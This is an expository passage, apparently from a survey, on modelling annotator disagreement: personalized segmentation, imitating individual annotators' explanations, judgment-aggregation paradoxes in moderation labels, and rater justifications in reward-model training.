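Training on all the radiologists' outlines helped to predict each individual's. The U-Net trained on radiologist 1 even matched radiologist 4's outlines better (75.8%) than the U-Net trained on radiologist 4 did. Evidently, much of what a network needs to learn to imitate one expert is common to all of them, so a high Dice score against one expert is weak evidence that the network has learned that expert's habits. A stronger test would check whether the output for radiologist 4 is closer to radiologist 4's outline than to the others'. Liu and colleagues report this comparison for the separate U-Nets but not for ProSeg.

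It's also unclear how well ProSeg separates preference from ambiguity. The match with individual experts fell from 82.1% to 81.0% when the ambiguity variable was removed, but only to 81.5% when the preference variable was removed. ProSeg has a separate image encoder for each expert, so the variable meant for ambiguity can also store an expert's habits.

When sampling freely, ProSeg produced less variety than the experts. Liu and colleagues report an average distance between two outputs of 0.221 for ProSeg and 0.183 for D-Persona, but describe ProSeg as less diverse. The two figures are presumably swapped, because only switching them fits the two energy distances and gives the same distance between experts, 0.295, for both methods. ProSeg's outputs would then differ by an average of 0.183, well below the experts' 0.295.

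*ProSona* (Elgebaly, Delopoulos and colleagues, 2025) lets the user describe a style instead of naming a person. It first trains a Probabilistic U-Net with an extra loss that pushes the union and intersection of the network's outputs towards those of the experts' masks. A second stage converts a prompt such as "conservative mask" or "inclusive mask" into a point in the latent space. The program then draws ten latent samples for the image, weights each by its similarity to that point, and decodes the weighted average. Moving gradually from one prompt to another makes the outline grow or shrink smoothly.

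On LIDC-IDRI, ProSona reached an average Dice score of 90.3%, the same as ProSeg, and an energy distance of 0.120, compared with 0.144 for D-Persona. The virtual annotators were again defined by ranking masks by area, so "conservative" and "inclusive" mean small and large masks. On prostate scans from four hospitals, average Dice hardly changed (87.03% against 86.96%). Each scan had one expert mask, and Elgebaly and colleagues added three more using networks trained on different hospitals' data, so the experiment tests whether a prompt can select a network's imitation of a hospital's style.

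If a developer only needs to know what share of experts would mark each pixel, modelling individuals may be unnecessary. Amit, Shichrur and colleagues (2023), in *Annotator Consensus Prediction for Medical Image Segmentation with Diffusion Models*, trained a network to draw the region that at least one expert marked, then the region that at least two marked, and so on up to all of them. Averaging these masks gives the share for each pixel. They compared this with averaging a network's predictions of each expert's mask. Modelling levels of agreement did better on all five tasks, with a soft Dice score of 84.6% against 76.9% on the hardest. On two of the five, ignoring the experts' identities worked about as well as using them, or better. The test sets had only four to 15 cases each, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

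### Conditioning a written explanation on its author

For written reasons, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026), in *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, built a system in April 2026 that predicts both the label and the explanation that each annotator would give. They used VariErr NLI, with its four annotators, and split it into 388 items for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. A classifier combines three vectors: one for the text, one learned for the annotator, and one for the annotator's gender, age, nationality and education. It then predicts that person's label or labels. A second model, Flan-T5, writes the explanation in one of two ways:

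- The post-hoc explainer receives a text prompt containing the item, a description of the annotator, a special token for that person and the classifier's label probabilities.
- The prefixed bridge explainer also receives the classifier's combined vector, which a small network converts into artificial word embeddings and places before the prompt.

| System | Label F1 | Word overlap with the annotator's explanation (ROUGE-L) | Similarity of meaning |
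|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifier without explanations | 70.5 | – | – |
| Post-hoc explainer | 92.3 | 24.5 | 51.0 |
| Prefixed bridge explainer | 93.9 | 24.0 | 53.4 |

Modelling explanations is unlikely to have caused the substantial improvement in label prediction that Sarumi and colleagues attribute to it. The post-hoc explainer has no trainable connection to the classifier, and the bridge is trained with the classifier frozen, so the explanations can't affect the classifier's training in either case. The baseline comes from an earlier paper, and a change in training or scoring since then could account for the improvement. The new scores are also surprisingly high for a dataset whose annotators later rejected 11% of their own explanations.

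The two explainers differed little in quality. The bridge's explanations were slightly closer in meaning to the originals, and the post-hoc explainer sometimes copied from its prompt. In one case, it wrote that the premise credits information technology rather than the financial sector, which supports contradiction, but ended with the classifier's probabilities, which favoured neutral.

The experiment can't establish whether demographics help, because each annotator's demographic details were enough to identify them. Three annotators were Chinese master's students and the fourth was a German postdoc, and no two had the same combination of gender, age, nationality and education. Sarumi and colleagues note that the postdoc's labels were the easiest to predict with the post-hoc explainer, but they rightly don't attribute this to age or education based on one person.

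### Are individual habits visible?

A month later, in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) first asked whether annotators have consistent habits that a model could learn. They used VariErr and a second dataset in which four people scored pairs of questions from −5 to 5 for how closely the two paraphrased each other, and explained each score.

A single VariErr explanation gives only weak evidence of who wrote it. A classifier that used 20 simple features, such as length, negation and quotation marks, identified the right annotator out of four 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A classifier that embedded the item, label and explanation together (turned them into a list of numbers representing their meaning) was right only 42% of the time, because the embedding mostly reflects what the item is about.

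To reduce the influence of the item, Chen and colleagues embedded the item separately from the label and explanation. If E₀ is the item's embedding and E₂ is the embedding of the label and explanation, both scaled to length 1, they computed

E₄ = E₂ − (E₂ · E₀) E₀

and rescaled the result. This removes the part of E₂ that points in the same direction as the item. Accuracy rose to 56.5%. They then averaged the E₄ vectors of many explanations by the same person, so that differences between items would largely cancel out. With 50 explanations in each average, accuracy reached 96.4%.

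The annotators' habits are real, but their effect is small. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the annotators' identities within each item, the average feature varied much less between annotators than it had with the real identities. Even with the real identities, the annotator accounted for only about 4% of the variation in an average feature on VariErr and 13% on the paraphrase task. Annotators were easier to identify on the paraphrase task, with 87.5% accuracy from a single response. One reason may be that they used the scale differently. One annotator gave low scores 59% of the time, while another gave high scores 79% of the time.

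### Training on the contrast between annotators

Chen and colleagues then trained small language models to imitate each annotator. They started with ordinary fine-tuning on the target annotator's labels and explanations. Their new method, cross-annotator preference optimization (CAPO), then pairs the target's response to each item with another annotator's response and trains the model to prefer the target's. It treats the other response as less typical of the target, not as wrong.

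For a response z, let r(z) be the log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the fine-tuned model that CAPO started from. The loss for a pair is

loss = −ln σ(0.1 × [r(target's response) − r(other's response)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At the start, both r values are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the target's response by 2 and lowers the other's by 3, the loss falls to 0.47.

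On VariErr, the two responses in a pair always have the same label, so the model has to learn from differences in the explanations. On the paraphrase task, their scores can differ by at most one point. In one VariErr example, the premise is that a man is "a bad lot" and the hypothesis is that he is dishonest. The target annotator chose neutral because bad people can be honest or dishonest. The fine-tuned model explained that the man might also be a good person, which was not the annotator's reason, while the CAPO model reproduced the annotator's distinction.

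The table shows results for the Qwen3 model with four billion parameters. To measure imitation, another language model compared each output with the four human answers to the same item and picked the most similar. Random guessing would pick the right annotator 25% of the time.

| Method | VariErr: label correct | VariErr: annotator recognized | Paraphrase: score correct | Paraphrase: annotator recognized |
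|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a profile and 50 examples | 54.5% | 28.2% | 41.5% | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 63.8% | 30.0% | 45.0% | 51.2% |
| CAPO | 62.7% | 32.8% | 45.5% | 56.0% |

On VariErr, CAPO's advantage over fine-tuning is 11 of 400 outputs. The gain was similar with a Llama model, where it averaged 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 7.5) across four orderings of the human answers shown to the judge. Two people who compared explanations for 50 VariErr samples also ranked CAPO first, fine-tuning second and prompting third.

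Scores based on groups of outputs are much higher. A classifier that averaged 20 outputs gave the intended VariErr annotator a probability of 0.87 for CAPO and 0.85 for fine-tuning. The comparison is slightly biased towards CAPO, because Chen and colleagues used a similar classifier to choose which version of the CAPO model to keep. The gap between 0.87 for a group and 33% for a single output matches what they found in the human data. A developer can expect such a model to sound like an annotator over many items, but shouldn't treat one output as that person's view of one item.

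### What consistent habits say about disagreement

These results support a limited version of the claim that disagreement is signal. If the differences between annotators were all random slips, pooling more explanations wouldn't make the writers easier to identify. But a consistent difference can come from a repeated misunderstanding or just a preference for long sentences. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that the simple writing features could predict linearly, groups of 20 explanations still identified the writer 98% of the time. Differences in reasoning could explain that result, but so could other aspects of style or a preference for certain labels.

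Pooling also discards some of the most useful disagreement. The measurement model that Chew and colleagues proposed separates an annotator's general tendencies from their interpretation of a particular item. Averaging over 50 items isolates the tendencies and cancels the interpretations, so an unusual but sound reason given on one item would have almost no effect on the average. To find out whether such a reason is signal, someone has to read it or ask the annotator again.

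### What it costs to model individuals

In Chen and colleagues' CAPO experiments, each of the four annotators supplied between 251 and 300 training examples, all with written explanations. Few projects collect that many per person. HateXplain's annotators averaged about 240 labels each, and fewer rationales. Computing is less of an obstacle, since the two stages of training take about 80 minutes on one data-centre GPU. However, each annotator needs a separate set of added parameters, because a single set shared by all four captured their differences much less well. Personalized reward models, which learn each rater's preferences, are also limited by the shortage of data per person.

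A model has no past annotations to learn from when an annotator is new. Prompting with fifty examples worked about as well as fine-tuning for recognizing annotators on the paraphrase task, at least with Qwen3, but less well for predicting labels on VariErr. Much larger models narrowed the gap, so prompting may become the easier option for annotators with few past annotations.

Modelling a person also means keeping a record that links all their work. Replacing names with numbers offers limited protection, because ten pooled VariErr explanations were enough to identify which of the four annotators wrote them 95% of the time. Identifying one person among thousands would be harder, but an employer with other samples of a worker's writing might be able to do it. Chen and colleagues recommend using such models only with consent, and warn against using them to infer private traits or impersonate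 people. A model can also keep producing reasons that the annotator would now withdraw, so developers should let annotators review their explanations before training on them.

Using demographic groups instead of individual histories invites stereotyping, even if it seems easier and less intrusive. If the only older woman in a project marks generously, a model conditioned on age and gender may attribute her habit to every older woman. Even summaries of a person's own work can mislead. When Qwen3 received only a written profile based on 50 of an annotator's VariErr responses, the explanations it wrote for that annotator resembled the annotator's own less than the explanations it wrote for other annotators did. A profile based on nationality and education would contain even less information about how the person reasons.

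### Can language models supply the missing explanations?

Written explanations are scarce, so in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could write them. They wanted to use a few people's labels to estimate how 100 people would label an NLI item. They used 341 items that had 100 labels each and also appeared in VariErr. They gave a model each item with its VariErr labels and explanations, and took the model's estimate from the probabilities it assigned to the three answers. They then replaced the human explanations with ones the model had written for the same labels.

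The table gives the total variation distance, which is the share of the 100 labels that would have to change for the two distributions to match.

| Information given to the model | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Item only | 0.284 | 0.289 |
| Human labels and human explanations | 0.269 | 0.223 |
| Human labels and model-written explanations | 0.266 | 0.226 |
| One model-written explanation for each possible label | 0.310 | 0.275 |

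With the human labels, model-written explanations worked as well as human ones. Without the labels, they worked less well, and with Llama 3 the results were worse than with no explanations. The comparison didn't include human labels without explanations, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. Chen and colleagues found that results got worse when they substituted explanations written for the same label on a different item. That could mean relevant explanations help, or only that irrelevant ones do harm.

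The human explanations also varied more than the sets that included model-written ones, in wording, in sentence structure and on an overall measure. A developer who generates explanations to fill gaps may therefore get a narrower range of reasons than people would give. The model also writes each reason to fit a label, so the reason may be one that nobody holds. Model-written explanations can reasonably help estimate how labels divide, but they can't replace an annotator's own account when the aim is to preserve what that person thought.

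### Which explanation to show or act on

If a model keeps every explanation, someone else has to choose between them. Kohl and colleagues suggest that a clinician who knows more about the patient could pick an outline, or that a diagnostic system could analyse each outline in turn. The first suggestion works only if the clinician has information that the scan lacks. Otherwise the clinician is another annotator, and may pick the outline that confirms their first impression. None of the experiments above tested this choice with clinicians or other users.

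The second suggestion at least shows when the choice of outline matters. If a lesion needs a biopsy under every plausible outline, the hospital can go ahead without deciding where the lesion's edge is. If only the largest outline would lead to a biopsy, the hospital has to weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary procedure, much as Elkan's rule weighs the two kinds of error. It also needs to know how likely the largest outline is. If an interface showed three outlines without their frequencies, an outline drawn by one expert in fifty would look as common as the usual one.

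## When the majority's reasons contradict the majority's verdict

A moderation team can keep every annotator's explanation on file, but it still has to remove a post or leave it up, and often has to tell the author why. If the team takes one majority vote on the verdict and another on each reason, the votes on the reasons may contradict the vote on the verdict, because reasons can imply a verdict. Majority voting on each pixel of an image mask can produce an odd shape but not this kind of contradiction, since marking one pixel never logically rules out marking another.

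The standard example comes from contract law. A court should find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges vote as follows:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in 1986, and it became known as the doctrinal paradox. List (2011), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, notes that a similar example had appeared in 1921. The paradox also arose in the US Supreme Court case *Arizona v. Fulminante*, which Porello (2017) describes in *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes*. A retrial required both that a confession was coerced and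 that it affected the outcome. Of the three justices whose votes Porello reproduces, each condition had the support of two, but only one justice accepted both.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls the general problem the discursive dilemma because it can affect any group that answers connected questions. Suppose a platform bans only posts that target a protected group and urge action against it.

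| | Targets a protected group? | Urges action? | Breaks the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Annotator 2 | yes | no | no |
| Annotator 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Even a unanimous verdict can conflict with the majority's reasons. In an example from List and Pettit, three employees will give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three vote against the sacrifice, even though a two-to-one majority accepts each condition.

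When any one of several reasons is enough for a verdict, a majority can reach that verdict even though no single reason has majority support. Suppose the platform bans only posts that contain a threat or a slur. One annotator sees only a threat, another sees only a slur, and a third sees neither. Two of the three would remove the post, but two say it contains no threat, and two say it contains no slur.

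Some policies avoid this problem. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, proves that majority voting avoids it exactly when the links between the questions can be written as conditions that each involve at most two questions. The rules "remove any post with a threat" and "remove any post with a slur" meet this test, and majority voting is safe under them because everyone who sees a threat or a slur also votes for removal. Adding "and remove nothing else" links all three questions in a single condition and makes the paradox possible.

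### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can solve the problem while meeting all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of consistent individual answers.
- Anonymity: it matters how many people gave an answer, not who they were.
- Systematicity: the group's answer to each question depends only on individuals' answers to that question, and the same standard applies to every question.
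- Collective rationality: the group answers every question, doesn't contradict itself, and accepts whatever follows from its answers.

The moderation example shows why they conflict. Two annotators think the post targets a protected group, two think it urges action, and two think it doesn't do both. Under anonymity and systematicity, statements with equal support must get the same treatment, so the annotators must collectively accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory. Rejecting all three is too, because rejecting the third means accepting that the post does both, which implies the first. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because all three statements have the same number of votes.

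The argument extends to any larger odd number of annotators. Adding one person who accepts both conditions and one who rejects both gives each of the three statements one more vote. With an even number, the annotators may split equally on whether the post meets both conditions, so the rule can't favour either side.

List reports a later theorem that if we drop anonymity but keep the other conditions, the only rule left is to always follow the same person. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) prove a similar result for numerical judgments, with the extra condition that if someone switches to the group's answer, that answer stays the same.

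Scores can conflict just as yes-or-no answers do. Suppose three annotators rate a response's risk as likelihood times harm, and their likelihood and harm scores are 1 and 4, 4 and 1, and 3 and 3. The median likelihood and median harm are both 3, which implies a risk of 9, but the median of the three risk scores is 4. Averaging also fails here, since the average likelihood times the average harm is 7.1, while the average risk score is 5.7. Averaging would work if the overall score were a weighted sum with fixed weights, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

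### Voting on the reasons or on the verdict

A premise-based procedure takes a majority vote on each reason and derives the verdict from the results, while a conclusion-based procedure takes a vote on the verdict alone. In the moderation example, the first removes the post and the second leaves it up.

The conclusion-based procedure follows the majority's verdict but gives no collective reason for it. The premise-based procedure gives a verdict with matching reasons, but it may overrule most or all of the annotators. It also gives them an incentive to misreport. If annotator 3 wants the post to stay up and can guess how the others will vote, they can change the result by falsely denying that the post urges action.

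Someone also has to decide which questions count as premises. A written moderation policy usually settles this. Without one, as List and Pettit point out, the group could just as well keep its verdict and give up one of the reasons.

If the questions have correct answers, we can compare how often each procedure gets the verdict right. Suppose three annotators independently judge each condition correctly 70% of the time. The majority is right about each condition with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. For a post that breaks the rule, the premise-based procedure is right only if the majority is right about both conditions, which has probability 0.784² = 0.615. A single annotator recognises both conditions with probability 0.7² = 0.49, so a majority vote on the verdict is right with probability 0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 = 0.485.

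| Conditions the post really meets | Premise-based verdict correct | Conclusion-based verdict correct | Procedures disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (breaks the rule) | 61.5% | 48.5% | 13.0% |
| One | 83.1% | 88.6% | 5.6% |
| Neither | 95.3% | 97.7% | 2.4% |

Voting on the reasons catches more violations, but voting on the verdict wrongly flags fewer permitted posts. Where violations are rare, voting on the verdict can therefore make fewer errors overall, even though it misses more than half of the violations. The choice between them depends partly on which error is worse, as did the choice of a voting threshold for words.

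The premise-based procedure has a clearer advantage if the reasons must be right too. It gets both conditions right 61.5% of the time, whatever the post, while at least two annotators get both right only 48.5% of the time. Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, find more generally that premise-based voting is clearly better for reaching the truth for the right reasons, and usually but not always better if any reasons will do. Training on rationales calls for the stricter standard because the model learns from the reasons as well as the verdict.

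Adding annotators can make the difference much larger. With 11 annotators, the premise-based procedure recognises 85.0% of violations, while the conclusion-based one falls to 47.3%. Each annotator recognises a violation slightly less than half the time, so a majority of a larger group is more likely to miss it. The conclusion-based procedure would improve with more annotators if each judged each condition correctly more than about 71% of the time, since 0.71² is just over one half.

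These figures depend on errors being independent. Dietrich and List warn that shared evidence can mislead everyone at once, so even a very large group may be wrong.

### Asking for facts changes the verdict

Premise-based voting assumes that annotators describe a post in the same way whether or not they are judging it. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with invented rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule banned anything with at least one of three features. For each rule, they used 2,000 images or texts and collected answers from 20 people per item in each of two conditions:

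- In the descriptive condition, people said which features were present without seeing the rule. The researchers then derived each person's verdict.
- In the normative condition, people saw the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and selected the features that justified their judgment.

The derived verdicts were harsher than the direct ones. For clothing and comments, the share of people whose answers implied a violation was on average up to 8 percentage points higher than the share who directly judged that there was one. For meals and dogs, it was 15 to 20 points higher. People who were judging violations also reported 11 of the 12 features less often than people who were not. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone.

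Models trained on the derived verdicts wrongly flagged more items when tested against direct judgments. The loss of accuracy was comparable to adding 20 to 40% label noise. The researchers derived each person's verdict from that person's own answers before averaging, so this is not the discursive dilemma but a separate reason to be careful with premise-based labels. A developer should show annotators the rule when asking about their reasons, and collect some direct verdicts to compare with the derived ones.

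### Labels and rationales from separate votes

Training data can contain the same contradiction. Suppose the three moderation annotators highlight the words behind each of their "yes" answers. A word-by-word majority vote would keep both the group's name and the call to action, but the majority label would be "allowed", so the merged example would pair that label with the evidence against it.

This is an inference from the logic of voting, and no published study appears to have measured how often separate votes produce such examples. The two procedures disagreed on 2 to 13% of posts in the calculation above, but those rates depend on the assumed accuracy and independence. A project that stores each annotator's yes-or-no answers could count the contradictions.

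When the reasons are highlighted words, contradicting the verdict may do limited damage, because attention can fall on words that count against a label as well as words that support it. Written reasons are riskier, because a model trained on "this post targets a protected group and urges action" together with the verdict "allowed" would learn to break the rule it is supposed to apply.

HateXplain avoids pairing a harmless label with incriminating words, because only flagged posts have rationales. But its annotators had to justify a fixed label, so some may have given reasons they didn't believe. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023), annotators chose their own labels and marked the evidence for them. Each record therefore contains one person's verdict and reasons, and the contradiction can arise only if someone later merges the records by voting on verdicts and reasons separately.

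Soft targets also avoid the contradiction. In the moderation example, the shares are 2/3 for each condition and 1/3 for the verdict. These shares are compatible because one third of the annotators accepted both conditions, one third accepted only the first, and one third accepted only the second. Shares are always compatible when each annotator's answers are consistent. Rounding each share to yes or no brings the contradiction back, as would applying a cut-off of 0.5 to each of a model's predictions.

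### Keeping verdicts and reasons together

The simplest remedy is to keep each annotator's verdict and reasons together. A developer who trains on one randomly chosen annotator per epoch should take both the label and the rationale from that person. This requires storing individual records, which also let developers check how well majority labels represent each annotator. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) reports that in one sentiment dataset, majority labels agreed very poorly with about a third of the annotators.

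If the project needs a single record, it can sometimes use the middle annotator's. This works when an odd number of annotators can be ordered from lenient to strict so that each answers "yes" whenever a more lenient one does. The middle annotator's answers then match the majority on every question, and they are consistent because one person gave them. In the moderation example, annotators 2 and 3 can't be ordered this way because each accepts a condition that the other rejects.

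A distance-based rule doesn't need such an order. It considers every consistent set of answers and picks the one with the fewest total differences from the annotators' sets. Endriss, Grandi and Porello prove in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) that finding this set is computationally hard in general, but a policy with two conditions has only four consistent sets to check. In the moderation example, each annotator's set differs from each of the other two in two answers, for a total of 4. Rejecting everything has a total of 5, so the three annotators' sets tie.

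Weights can break the tie. If the verdict counts double, annotator 2's and annotator 3's sets win with a total of 5 each, and the post stays up. If each reason counts double instead, annotator 1's set wins with 6, and the post comes down. The developer still has to decide whether reasons or verdicts matter more, but the result will be consistent either way.

Another option is to leave some questions unanswered. List explains that a group deciding these three questions can't contradict itself if it accepts an answer only when more than two thirds support it. Any three majorities of that size share at least one member, who would have to hold the contradictory answers personally. But with three annotators, the rule requires unanimity, so the moderation example would have no result and the post would have to go to someone else.

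The project can also record agreement on the verdict without agreement on the reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such cases "incompletely theorized agreements" in a 1995 article of that name, and argues that judges and citizens can often settle a particular case even though they disagree about the principles behind it. In the moderation example, the project would record "allowed" and note that one annotator found no call to action and another found no protected group. Nobody would have to draft a statement that both would sign, as a mediator might.

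Such an agreement may not hold in the next case. Suppose another post uses the same disputed wording against a clearly protected group. Annotator 3 no longer has a reason to allow it and joins annotator 1, so the majority now favours removal. This change is predictable from the annotators' separate reasons, but a model trained only on the first verdict would have no basis for predicting it.

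## Written justifications in preference training

In preference training, a rater reads two chatbot responses to the same prompt and chooses the better one. A reward model learns to give higher scores to the responses that raters chose, and the chatbot then learns to write responses that score well. Some projects also collect preference justifications, in which raters explain their choices.

Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

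P(A preferred) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the same function as in CAPO, the method for imitating individual annotators. The loss is again a negative logarithm, here of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If A leads by 2 points, its probability is 0.88, so the loss is 0.13 if the rater chose A and 2.13 if the rater chose B.

The loss depends only on the prompt, the two responses and the choice, so any written justification is unused at this stage. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what is lost with the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. One rater may care most about accuracy, another about referring the user to an expert, and a third about calming the user down. Suppose two raters choose a response that cheerfully recommends seeing a doctor, one for the recommendation and the other for the cheerfulness.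 Their recorded choices are identical, but they would disagree if the next pair were a frightening referral and a soothing response with no referral.

### How HelpSteer merges its raters

Two datasets from the chipmaker NVIDIA include written justifications. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five people compare each pair of responses. Raters chose a score from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with no option for a tie, or marked both responses as invalid. They also wrote justifications, which averaged about 100 words. The researchers then merged the scores:

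1. Keep the three scores that are closest to one another.
2. Discard the pair if those three scores span more than 2 points.
3. Average the three scores and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Leave the pair out of training if the result is 0.

The first two examples below are the researchers' own, and the third is invented.

| Raters' scores | Scores kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | Discarded (span of 4) |
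| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | Average of −0.33 rounds to 0, so not used |
| −3, 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | Response 2 is slightly better |

In the third example, suppose the first rater checked the facts and found a dangerous error in Response 2, while the others liked its layout. The procedure drops the only rater who noticed the error and trains the reward model to prefer the response that contains it.

These filters removed about 30% of the pairs, leaving 7,118. Agreement between raters, measured with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Much of that rise is an automatic result of deleting scores that disagree, as with peer review in VariErr.

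*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same procedure for a larger dataset of 40,476 pairs, which covers general questions, science, computer code and 13 languages other than English. Three to five raters again judged each pair, but they wrote only 10 to 50 words of justification. The researchers also discarded a pair if any rater found both responses invalid. Their reward models appear to learn only from the merged scores, not from the justifications.

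### Training on the justifications

Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the justifications by training a language model to read two responses, write a justification and then give a verdict. They scored the model on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known answers. Its "Chat-Hard" category, which pairs good responses with better ones, is closest to the raters' task.

| What the model learned to write | Overall | Chat-Hard | Reasoning |
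|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three raters' justifications per pair | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| One rater's justification per pair | 86.1 | 71.7 | 87.2 |
| Only the sentence stating the preference | 88.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| Only the number of the better response | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| Nothing (best score-based reward model) | 94.1 | 85.7 | 98.1 |

Training on verdicts alone worked better overall than training on justifications. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns why a response is better more effectively by working it out itself than from people's explanations. But on Chat-Hard, the model trained on several justifications beat the one trained on verdicts. It scored lower overall mostly because of mathematics and coding, where justifications of general responses probably taught it little. Small differences in these scores are unreliable because the researchers also used RewardBench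 scores to choose which version of each model to report.

The researchers handled conflicting reasons in two ways. For the single-justification version, they randomly picked one rater whose score matched the merged score, so that model was never trained on dissenting reasons. The larger set has 24,698 justifications, an average of 2.71 per pair. This gives about 9,100 pairs, so the set must include those on which opposing scores cancelled out. If the researchers trained on the whole set, the training data included some pairs with opposite verdicts and a reason for each. The multiple-justification model still did better than the single-justification model, but it also had almost four times as many examples.

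Justifications may not need merging, because a language model learns a probability for each whole text, whereas a squared loss on masks pulls a model towards the average of the marks. If two raters in three praise a response's detail and the third complains about its length, a well-trained model should write the praise about twice as often as the complaint. This keeps the two reasons separate, much as the Probabilistic U-Net does with whole outlines. However, a judge that always writes its most likely justification would never produce the complaint.

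CAPO goes further and trains on the contrast between one person's explanation and another's. A developer could also keep the ordinary preference loss and add a second term for predicting the justification. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites more general evidence that combining ratings, comparisons and written descriptions can produce better reward models than using any one of them alone.

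Some reward models write their own reasons. In a 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues trained a model to critique a response before scoring it. The best such models reached 84.2% on the RM-Bench benchmark and 75.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 82.4% and 73.7% for ordinary reward models. The critique-writing models also started from a different language model, so the critiques may not explain the whole gain. Averaging the scores from 32 critiques raised the results to 85.5% and 78.6%. If the critiques conflict, the average hides the conflict, just as averaging raters' scores does. A critique that leads to the right score may also give a reason that no rater had.

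### What raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual judgments behind two datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every preference was slight. This was true of 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Each response had at least one rater who strongly preferred it in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

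The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and classified the causes. A pair can have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
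| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |

The samples had only 50 to 100 pairs per dataset, so each figure could be wrong by ten points or more. HelpSteer2 has no disagreements about safety because its developers removed unsafe prompts and responses beforehand. The dataset with the richest written reasons therefore leaves out many of the value conflicts where reasons would be most useful.

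Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from differences in what people want rather than from raters' errors, but their method can't fully support this. The taxonomy has no category for careless or arbitrary choices, and almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a researcher looking for a sensible cause will usually find one. The "errors" category is also ambiguous, because a rater may have overlooked a false statement, which is a mistake, or noticed it and judged it unimportant. The raters' own justifications could help distinguish these cases.

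### Reward models with a place for disagreement

A reward model trained on every individual choice can capture how raters split. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, the score gap that best fits their choices is 0.85, because σ(0.85) = 0.70. Training on only the majority label keeps widening the gap. But even with individual choices, a 50/50 split gives a gap of 0 whether the raters hardly cared or felt strongly in opposite directions.

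Zhang and colleagues address this with a distributional reward model, which predicts a mean and a variance for each response instead of a single score. The gap between two responses then has its own distribution. A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of up to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Training matches these probabilities to the raters' shares. Suppose two responses have equal means and independent scores:

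| Standard deviation of each score | Tie | Slight preference | Strong preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 28% | 43% | 29% |

An ordinary reward model could give a gap of 0 in both cases. The distributional model can distinguish shared indifference from a real split.

The researchers tested how well each model identified strongly diverging pairs. The detection score is an AUC, as in the MAGI results, but it runs from 0 to 1, so random guessing scores 0.5. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small score gap as a sign of disagreement.

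| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model | 0.638 | 0.400 | – | – |
| Mean and variance | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over ratings from 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

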